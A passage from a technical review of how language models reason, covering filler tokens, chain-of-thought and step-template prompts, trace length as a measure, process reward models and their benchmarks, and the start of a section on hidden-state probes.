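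In a follow-up in December 2024, Bharadwaj tried to recover the hidden working from a similar model. Where the model wrote a dot, its second-ranked token usually came from the missing solution. Choosing the highest-ranked token other than a dot produced readable steps without reducing accuracy. This is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than it seems, because the model had also learned to write solutions in full. Each recovered token went back in as input, which may have switched the model to that format. The dots may also have been unnecessary, since the lists had only seven items and Pfau and colleagues' model had learned lists of six without any dots.

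Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. Adding a count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised this to 51%, as did adding 300 words of dummy Latin or stating the problem five times. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the same model solved 90.6%, so filler gave about an eighth of the gain that written reasoning did. Because the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, Greenblatt could not tell whether filler helped with anything besides arithmetic.

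*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger effects on some tasks. On short systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On questions that required adding two remembered facts, such as two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit on these tasks, as expected, because computation at those positions cannot use the question.

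Brauer and colleagues also converted DeepSeek V3's hidden states into tokens while it solved the equations. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. With filler dots, the values appeared across many positions, but in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately. This matches the theory's account of filler as extra width. Two prompts can therefore add the same number of tokens but cause different kinds of computation.

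### A prompt as a choice of what to write down

So far, the argument explains why a model should write steps, but not which ones. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works*, proposed an answer. They suppose that the hidden state contains n bits of information about the problem, such as a counter, a running total, or a flag for whose turn it is in a game. A step of text is short, so it can record only s of those bits. The prompt, or the model if the prompt is vague, sets a *step template* that determines which bits the model writes each time. The number of possible templates is

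C(n, s) = n! / (s! (n − s)!).

With n = 10 and s = 3, this is (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120. If one of the ten bits is the running parity and the task needs it at every step, the template's other two bits can be any of the remaining nine. That gives C(9, 2) = 36 templates that include the parity, so a template chosen at random would work 30% of the time. If the task needs two particular bits, only 8 of the 120 templates contain both. Models do better than chance because they have learned which quantities usually matter. But Zhang and colleagues argue that "think step by step" still leaves too much to guesswork.

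One test of this idea used two templates for parity. The model saw a list of letters and had to say whether the number of *a*'s was even. With the good template, it was told to keep a count and write the current value after every letter. With the poor template, it was told to write only whether each letter was an *a*, then decide. For the letters a, b, a, a, b, a, the good template produces 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, and the answer follows from the last number. The poor one produces yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, so the model still has to work out whether the number of yeses is even, which is the original problem.

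The table shows the percentage of right answers from GPT-4o mini, with 1,000 problems for each figure.

| Task and list length | Direct answer | "Think step by step" | Good template | Poor template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 20 letters | 57.9 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 49.9 |
| Parity, 35 letters | 53.3 | 64.7 | 78.1 | 51.2 |
| Counting "ab" and "ba" pairs, 10 letters | 59.9 | 70.7 | 98.6 | 78.9 |
| Moving odd positions to the front, 8 letters | 22.9 | 24.6 | 65.4 | 2.0 |
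| Sorting, 10 letters | 24.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 20.4 |

Each figure comes from 1,000 problems, so a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be noise. On parity, the poor template removed the whole benefit of writing steps, although it also made the model write something for every letter. On sorting, a plain request for steps did worse than no steps. The "poor" template beat the plain request on ten-letter pair counting, so its label was not always right.

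The experiment gives strong evidence that the content of the steps matters, but it did not test the formula, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure n or s for any model. They also made the poor templates bad on purpose, so the gaps do not show how much ordinary prompts differ.

The parity result even counts against a simple version of their account. The poor template's list of yeses and noes contains all the information needed to answer the question, but the template omits the work of combining it. With the good template, each step does part of the combining, so the last step is trivial. The theory of serial computation explains this difference better than the idea of selecting bits does.

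### Is a hidden state a set of separate bits?

The formula treats the hidden state as a list of n independent facts, any s of which the model could write down equally easily. A real hidden state is a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. One with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits of storage, but that is a poor guide to how many useful facts it contains, because each fact may be spread over many numbers that also contribute to other facts.

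Brauer and colleagues provide some evidence that models keep useful quantities in a readable form. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts over a row of dots, the first fact was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. An automatic method that used no labels found the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases when a language model helped to interpret its output. Without that help, the right value was among the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases.

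They also tested whether the model used these values. On questions that added one remembered fact to a given number, they copied the stored contents of the dot positions from one question into another. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but the model switched to that answer only 13% of the time.

The results support a loose version of the assumption, on tasks chosen for their clear intermediate values. They don't support treating one hidden state as a list of bits, since the values were spread over different layers and positions. They also show that later positions can read the hidden states of earlier ones directly, which is how the copied contents changed the answer. Text is therefore not the only thing that passes from one step to the next, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues suppose.

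The formula also ignores that a step can compute and write something the hidden state did not already contain, such as the new parity after reading a bit. If a step can write any yes-or-no function of ten bits, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities, compared with ten if it can only copy one of the bits. The 120 templates help show why wording matters, but they don't measure how hard it is to find a good prompt.

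### Trace length as a proxy

The obvious way to score computation is to count the tokens in the trace, which takes almost no effort and requires no answer key. The theory also partly supports this measure, because a model whose trace grows with the input can solve problems that a model limited to a very short trace probably cannot.

But a token count does not distinguish useful steps from useless ones. The two parity templates each produce one entry per letter, and their accuracies on 20 letters were 95.3% and 49.9%. Measuring the longest chain of dependent steps would work better. In the running count, each entry relies on the one before, so 20 letters give a chain of 20 steps, while in the list of yeses and noes, each entry relies only on the input, so the longest chain is one step. This measure requires working out which steps rely on which, and it assumes that the text reflects the model's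 actual computation, which is disputed.

More tokens can also lower accuracy. On generated arithmetic problems, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% with no filler to 58.7% with filler counting to 100, then fell to 55.5% with filler counting to 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler counting to 100, but rose to 68.3% when the prompt stated the problem ten times. Brauer and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off and then declined at long lengths.

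Real reasoning traces are harder to interpret because models write more on harder questions. Suppose a model uses 200 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and 2,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Pooling the questions would make long traces look harmful, even if the model would have gotten only 10% of the hard questions right without them. A fair comparison needs traces of different lengths for the same question.

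In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues sampled several traces for each question from reasoning-trained models and found that the shortest were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. Cutting traces short wouldn't necessarily help, because a trace may be short because the model found a good approach early, or long because it kept returning to a bad one.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues directly varied how much models reasoned. They built tasks on which models performed worse with more reasoning, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. Some models became more distracted by those details as they reasoned for longer. Because the researchers designed the tasks to expose such failures, the results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

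Together, these results suggest that accuracy usually rises with length until the model has done the computation the question requires, then levels off or falls. The turning point depends on the question and the model. A longer trace is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is better, and a shorter one is good evidence only if accuracy has not dropped. Length is most useful as a measure of compute, reported alongside accuracy.

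### When models reason without being asked

The computational view implies that a step-by-step prompt should help most when a problem needs serial work and the model would not otherwise do it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) tested the first condition by combining results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompts helped a lot with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, the prompts made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

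Holtzman and Tan recount in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that developers began calling step-by-step reasoning "inference-time compute" and built it into the training of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They dispute that raw computation was the original insight, arguing that the early prompts worked by evoking a pattern from the training text, in which written reasoning tends to come before correct answers. The two explanations are compatible, since the pattern could lead the model to write the steps and the steps could still supply the computation.

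In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025), Meincke and colleagues measured how much asking a model to reason step by step still helped. For models without reasoning training, it generally raised average accuracy a little, but it also made answers more variable and caused some errors on questions the models would otherwise have got right. For reasoning-trained models, it improved accuracy little or not at all and took noticeably more time and tokens.

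In Ariel and colleagues' 2026 results for Qwen4-Max, the step-by-step prompt did only slightly better than a request for the answer alone, because the model often reasoned anyway. Its advantage was much larger over answers too short to contain any reasoning. The reasoning was still valuable, but whether it happened no longer depended on the prompt.

Many reasoning models now have effort settings, so a user who wants more computation can choose a higher setting instead of looking for a phrase that produces longer traces. A comparison of prompts should therefore hold the setting fixed and report the tokens used. If one prompt scores higher than another only because it makes the model write twice as much, a higher effort setting might give the same gain.

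The wording can still affect what the model does with its computation. GEPA's prompts, for instance, raised the accuracy of two reasoning models on MATH-500, though Giummarra and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better answer formatting. Step templates might help such models the same way they helped GPT-4o mini. The benefit will likely be smaller on a task like parity, where a model that reasons at length will probably keep a count without being told to. It could be larger on an unfamiliar task, where the user can specify a quantity that the model would not otherwise track.

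## The case for scoring the written steps with process reward models

A long trace can be full of mistakes, so its length doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. To check the reasoning automatically, researchers can use a process reward model (PRM), a language model trained to score each step of a trace, usually with the probability that the step is correct. If the scores are reliable, they could distinguish a prompt that produces right answers through sound steps from one that produces just as many through errors that happen to cancel.

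The usual rival is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives a whole solution one score. Both kinds of model learn from labelled solutions. An ORM's label is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, so a program can supply it. A PRM needs a label yᵢ for every step i, which takes a human reader or a substitute for one. If rᵢ is the model's score for step i, training minimises

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ].

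This loss is smallest when correct steps score near 1 and incorrect steps score near 0. The simplest way to train an outcome reward model (ORM) uses the same loss, with a single term for the whole solution.

Researchers usually test both kinds of reward model with best-of-N. They sample N solutions to a question, keep the one the reward model ranks highest, and check its final answer. The standard baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common of the N answers and needs no reward model.

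### The founding experiment

Most later work builds on an OpenAI experiment reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. In the main experiment, one fixed model generated all the solutions. It was fine-tuned from GPT-4 to put each step on its own line. The researchers did not try to improve this generator, because they wanted to know how well a reward model could choose among its solutions.

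Human labellers read solutions to competition problems from MATH and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also moves towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Labellers knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one route. For about 95% of the data, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

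Stopping at the first mistake made process and outcome labels easier to compare. Both show that every step is right in a fully correct solution and that there is a mistake somewhere in an incorrect one, but process labels also show where the first mistake is.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose convincing wrong solutions to label, ones that their best PRM so far had scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, whereas labelling random solutions would have spent much of the budget on obvious mistakes. After each of ten rounds, they retrained the PRM and used it to choose the next batch. About 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

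To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, which is the estimated probability that all k steps are correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product changed the main result by less than a point, although the product gives slightly lower scores to solutions with more steps.

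The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method chose among the same solutions.

| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| 234 exam questions, 100 solutions each | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

On MATH, the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The exam questions came from American school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from two mathematics contests. All of them were too recent to be in the generator's pretraining data. The ORM did worse than majority voting on each of the three school exams, by 11 points in calculus, so its small overall lead over majority voting came from the contests. Each school exam had only 45 to 60 questions, so the results for single subjects are rough.

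### Separating the labels from the data

The PRM's 5.8-point lead over the ORM on MATH does not measure the value of step labels, because the two models learned from different solutions. The ORM trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the PRM's, which included the solutions the PRM was most likely to score incorrectly. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have caused another problem, because so few of them reach the right answer. Final-answer checking also gave the ORM some misleading labels, because it marks a solution with the right answer as correct even when the reasoning is wrong.

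Lightman and colleagues dealt with both problems in a smaller experiment, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large PRM labelled each step, up to the first one it gave more than a 20% chance of being negative.
- The large PRM labelled the whole solution, as right only if it accepted every step.
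- A program labelled the whole solution by its final answer.

They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to choose among 500 solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best choices at every size of training set, and whole-solution labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than final-answer labels. Final-answer labels did worst because they reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning, while step labels did best because they also show where a mistake is.

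This is stronger evidence than the headline comparison. The test was scored on real final answers, so a reward model could not do better just by copying the large PRM's mistakes. The result still covers only competition mathematics, and the step labels came from a model.

The researchers used the same set-up to test their method of choosing solutions to label, which favoured convincing wrong answers. They estimated that this method made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. That figure comes from the slopes of fitted lines, and the result for the largest training set fell slightly below its line.

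Every best-of-N test here compares solutions that one generator wrote for the same question. Lightman and colleagues never varied the prompt, so they did not test whether a prompt with a higher average PRM score is better.

### Why easier problems showed little difference

An earlier comparison at DeepMind had found almost no advantage for PRMs. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) sampled 96 solutions to each grade-school problem from GSM8K. When an ORM guided the choice among them, 14.8% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% when a PRM did. Among solutions with right answers, 4.4% contained a bad step with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

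Lightman and colleagues attribute the different results to the amount of labelling. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and the smaller OpenAI experiment suggests that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Because the DeepMind team had so few labels, it also started training the PRM from the finished ORM, which left the two models with much in common.

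The ORM had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, because a bad step rarely leads to the right answer in these problems. Bad steps often do lead to right answers in olympiad problems, so an ORM should be a worse guide to the steps there.

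A more recent comparison fits this explanation. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) built an ORM and a PRM from the same small Qwen model, trained them on the same data and had each choose from 128 solutions per question. The PRM led by 1 point on a set derived from GSM8K and by 5.4 points on MATH. When they built both reward models from a Llama model, the MATH lead was only 2 points, which is within the noise for 500 problems. At least one of the 128 solutions was correct for 90.2% of the MATH problems, but the Qwen-based PRM picked a correct one for only 54.6%.

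The DeepMind study's results on reasoning errors make a stronger case for scoring steps than its final-answer results do. The study compared a model trained on its own solutions, keeping any that reached the right answer, with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers came with a bad step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution, to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

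### Two meanings of a good step

Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that is incorrect or that one would have to undo to reach the solution. This definition combines two ideas that later researchers separated. *Local validity* is whether the step is correct given the question and the steps before it. *Continuation value* is the probability that a model, continuing from that step, reaches the right answer:

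Q(s₁, …, s_t) = P(right final answer | question, s₁, …, s_t).

Continuation value depends on which model does the continuing, whereas validity does not.

Suppose someone buys 7 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 15, and wants to know how many are left. A model answers this correctly 60% of the time. The table shows one of its traces, with invented values.

| Step | Valid? | Continuation value | Change |
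|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Writes 7 × 12 = 74 | No | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Checks the product and corrects it to 84 | Yes | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| Writes 84 − 15 = 69 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The restatement is valid but useless. It would get a full validity score, and its continuation value is as high as it was before the step. Only the change in continuation value, which is zero, shows that the step made no progress. The false product is invalid, but its continuation value is well above zero because the model sometimes corrects the error. If a scorer multiplies validity scores, that one step gives the whole trace a low score, even though the trace corrects the error and reaches the right answer.

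The changes add up to 0.40, the final result of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.60. The intermediate values cancel like this in any trace, so changes in continuation value divide up credit for the outcome but add no separate judgement of the trace as a whole.

Which score is better depends on its purpose. A search for right answers needs a score that shows which steps make them more likely. But a false step can have a high continuation value, so judging a prompt on more than final-answer accuracy requires scoring whether each step is valid.

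### Labels from sampled completions

Continuation value is popular largely because it requires no human labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut each solution after every step and had a model, the completer, finish it eight times from each cut. A program then compared the eight answers with the correct answer. The *soft* label is the share of completions that were right, and the *hard* label is 1 if at least one was right. If two of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

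The researchers checked the hard labels against their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step, 86% of the labels were correct. More completions made the labels worse, because a step gets a hard label of 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer. If each completion from a wrong step has a 5% chance of recovering, the step is labelled 1 with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of completions. That is 19% for four completions, 34% for eight and 96% for 64. Hard labels can't distinguish this step from a valid step in a problem that the completer solves only 5% of the time, because both have the same probability of being labelled 1.

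Despite this noise, the resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 44.5% of the MATH test problems when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An ORM reached 40.4% and majority voting 39.4%. The PRM also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their larger dataset and to PRM800K's solutions having come from GPT-4 rather than from the kind of model they were scoring.

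Sampling completions after every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the work with a binary search, which tests the midpoint of a solution, moves to the half that contains the first error, and repeats. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16. The search assumes that a solution can be recovered at any point before the first error but not after it.

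In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team later found that sampled labels look good mainly because of how researchers test them. They compared PRMs trained on labels from three sources. They tested each PRM by best-of-8 on seven sets of questions, and by how well it found the first error in a solution, scored as an average F1 (explained below).

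| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 scores differ only slightly, and none of the three PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The gaps are large in error-finding, where the PRM trained on human labels did best with less than a third of the data.

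Best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer of the solution a PRM selects. The PRM's score doesn't improve when it rejects a correct answer reached through a false step, and it drops when the PRM picks a sound solution with a wrong answer. Researchers who tune a PRM for best-of-N may end up with something close to an outcome reward model (ORM). For four published PRMs, the lowest-scoring step in more than 40% of solutions was the last one, which contains the answer. The reliance on final answers also weakens the evidence that Math-Shepherd is better than PRM800K, because the two were compared using best-of-N.

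Zhang and colleagues then kept only solutions for which the sampled labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. PRMs trained on these solutions were much better at finding errors. In best-of-8, the 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 69.3% and an ORM of the same size reached 68.9%, so step scores hardly improved the choice of answers.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose scoring each step by its advantage, the reinforcement learning term for the change in continuation value. They reject validity as the target, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a right answer.

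A search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest continuation values can keep a bad step because it started from a good position. If one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.20 to 0.40, the search ranks the harmful step higher. Adding the change in the chance of success to each step's score gives the helpful step more credit.

The model used to measure progress, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, should not be the one writing the solution. It also shouldn't be too strong. A very strong prover succeeds whatever the last step was, so every change is near zero. One way to make a prover is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any is right. If its chance with one attempt is Q, its chance with K is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. For a good step with Q = 0.3 and a poor one with Q = 0.1, the gap between them is

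- 0.20 with one attempt,
- 0.42 with four attempts,
- 0.03 with 32 attempts.

In experiments with a small Gemma model, four attempts worked best for guiding a search. A weaker prover can also help a stronger model. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma was a better prover for the 27-billion version than the 27-billion version itself.

On MATH, searches guided by progress were over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions, for the same compute. The method also avoided a failure that Setlur and colleagues saw when they trained models on a strong prover's continuation values. Those models learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve it afterwards.

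Setlur and colleagues judged every method by final answers, so their results show that progress is a good guide for finding right answers, but not that it identifies sound reasoning.

### How well PRMs find errors

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether a model can find the first false step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each solution or declared it correct. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed, and they discarded about 30%. Judging steps is therefore hard even for experts, and the solutions that remain are probably easier to judge than average.

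The score combines two accuracies: a, the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and b, the share of correct solutions it accepts. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors a model finds and the share of correct solutions it accepts, so a model that accepts everything has an F1 of 0. On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd PRM found 14.2% of the errors and accepted 73.0% of the correct solutions, which gives an F1 of 23.8.

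The next table gives F1 scores that the Qwen team published in January 2025. GPT-4o and o1-mini are general models that the team prompted to act as judges.

| Model | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
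| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

These models are old, but the PRMs among them have held up surprisingly well. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although a new method beat it on the MATH portion. General models have improved much faster. A small reasoning model from 2024 already beat every PRM in the table, so today's leading models would probably be even better judges.

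Solutions with right answers but false steps matter most for comparing prompts, because they count as correct when only the final answer is scored. ProcessBench has 521 of them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM located the error in about two-thirds of these solutions, and the Math-Shepherd PRM in about one in seven.

In the earlier example, prompts A and B each gave 80 right answers, but 2 of A's and 20 of B's rested on unsound traces. On olympiad-level problems, the larger Qwen PRM finds about 65% of such errors and wrongly rejects about 20% of correct solutions. At those rates, it would flag roughly 17 of A's right answers and 25 of B's. It would rank the prompts correctly but understate the gap between them, showing 8 instead of 18. This estimate assumes that the PRM has the same error rates on both prompts' traces, which nobody has established.

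*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of faults. GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, which gave 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. The nine categories of fault include contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular reasoning and redundant steps. People scored 83.8 overall. The best model, an early reasoning version of Gemini, scored 68.8, and the larger Qwen PRM scored 68.2.

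The PRMs were weakest on redundant steps, where they averaged 50.5, compared with 80.2 for people. Even the larger Qwen PRM scored only 50.4. This is unsurprising for a model trained to detect false steps, because redundant steps are usually true. Such a PRM would therefore deduct little from a prompt that makes a model restate the question several times.

PRMBench has two weaknesses that ProcessBench avoids. Its errors are mostly artificial, and it shares material with PRM800K, the most widely used human-labelled training set. Because of this overlap, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes PRMs trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison.

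### Traces that correct themselves

The step labels in ProcessBench and PRM800K stop at the first error. This made sense when models seldom went back over their work, but reasoning-trained models often try an approach, find a mistake and change course. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes this problem in its own method, which assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is. If a later step corrects an earlier one, a solution can contain errors and still be a good argument for its answer.

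In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects existing PRMs. They collected solutions with right answers, some free of errors and others with errors that the model had later corrected. They then counted how often each PRM judged a solution correct.

| PRM | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM, 7B | 93% | 59% |
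| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 79% | 27% |

A prompt that tells a model to check its work could lower the PRM score because the model would write out its corrections, even if the prompt made the answers more reliable.

Yang and colleagues proposed a different labelling rule, which counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error but right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. They had a language model label 1.7 million samples this way and trained a PRM on them. The PRM classified steps in long traces with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. Some of that lead may come from the test itself, because the other PRMs were trained with different labelling rules.

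Sampled completions are even less reliable on these traces, because a completion can fix a false step and make it look valid. When Yang and colleagues used two different models to complete the same 1,000 solutions, the resulting hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions grew longer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to repair the labels by having a language model check whether each successful completion explicitly corrected the step. If it did, the success no longer counts in that step's favour.

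*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) scores the whole trace as well as its steps. For the whole-trace score, a model solves the problem several times by following a template of the trace's approach, and the score is how often its answers are right. This rewards a good plan even if the original trace carried it out clumsily, but it requires an answer key and several extra solutions per trace.

### Generative PRMs and information gain

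The term "generative PRM" has two meanings. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses it for any PRM that gives its verdict as a predicted token, which includes the original OpenAI model. In more recent papers, it often means a PRM that writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict. Such a PRM can redo a calculation or test a claim on an example, and a person can read why it rejected a step. Zhang, Shan and colleagues note that these methods are complicated to train and take a lot of compute to run. Compute matters when a comparison of prompts involves thousands of traces, as it may, and small probes on hidden states need far less of it.

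*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge steps without step labels. The model reasons about a solution, judges its steps and predicts whether the final answer is right, but it is rewarded only for that last prediction. Its step judgements still improve, much as Uesato and colleagues' ORM learned to recognise bad steps. The paper's explanation requires that the validity of the steps determine the outcome. This condition fails when a solution reaches the right answer through false steps, and an outcome score already misses those cases.

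*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also trains a PRM without step labels, instead using a language model's ability to evaluate solutions. The PRM may miss the same errors as the model it learned from.

Information gain offers another way to label steps without human readers. In its basic form, it measures how much a step raises the probability that a model assigns to the known right answer a*:

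gain(t) = log P(a* | question, s₁, …, s_t) − log P(a* | question, s₁, …, s_{t−1}).

If a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is 1 bit. A step that only restates the question should gain almost nothing. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the gain directly instead of sampling completions and counting successes. But the method still needs an answer key, and it gives a positive score to any false step that makes the correct answer more likely.

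*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) trains a PRM on a contrastive version of this measure. On PRMBench, this PRM's overall score was 22% higher than that of a PRM trained on labels from sampled completions, and 11% higher than that of one trained on progress labels of the kind Setlur and colleagues use. It also did better than the PRM trained on sampled labels on all four parts of ProcessBench, though that was a weak baseline, with an average F1 of 27.7. The results favour information gain over sampling as a source of labels, but they give no reason to prefer it to careful human labels.

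### Outside mathematics

Most evidence for PRMs comes from mathematics, where steps are explicit and experts can usually agree on whether one is false. Lightman and colleagues found some transfer to chemistry and physics exams, but many of those questions also require calculation. In law, medicine or planning, a step may be reasonable without being provably right.

Researchers have responded by building PRMs for particular fields. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols, predicts the type of any error, and judges the protocol as a whole. The paper cites similar models for science and medicine. Benchmarks are also covering a wider range of tasks. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logical and scientific reasoning and records the reason for each error. *GPRM* (2026) includes tests of finding the earliest critical mistake made by AI agents as they carry out simulated household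 tasks, shop online or answer research questions.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested step scores on linear algebra and logical inference. It divided traces into steps in several ways and scored the steps with a language-model judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes. Where a plausible step score existed, it worked for only one kind of task. The experiment concerned training rather than comparing prompts, so a score that failed there might still help to compare traces. But the result suggests that a PRM needs to be validated again for each new kind of problem, with people checking a sample of steps.

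## The case for scoring hidden states with probes

A process reward model works only from the text of a trace, which is a small part of what the language model computed to produce it. For every token, Llama-3.1-8B computes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, about 131,000 numbers in all. Some researchers argue that these numbers are a better guide to the quality of the reasoning than the words. If they are right, a small trained classifier, called a probe, could score traces without an answer key and with very little computation.

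Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that hidden states are a fixed function of the question and the text so far, so strictly speaking they can't contain more information than that text. A probe can therefore do no better than the best possible predictor that works from the text, but that predictor might have to be as large as the model itself. The practical claim is that the model has already interpreted the problem, and a probe can extract the result with little compute.

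### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

P(right | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The weights in w also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

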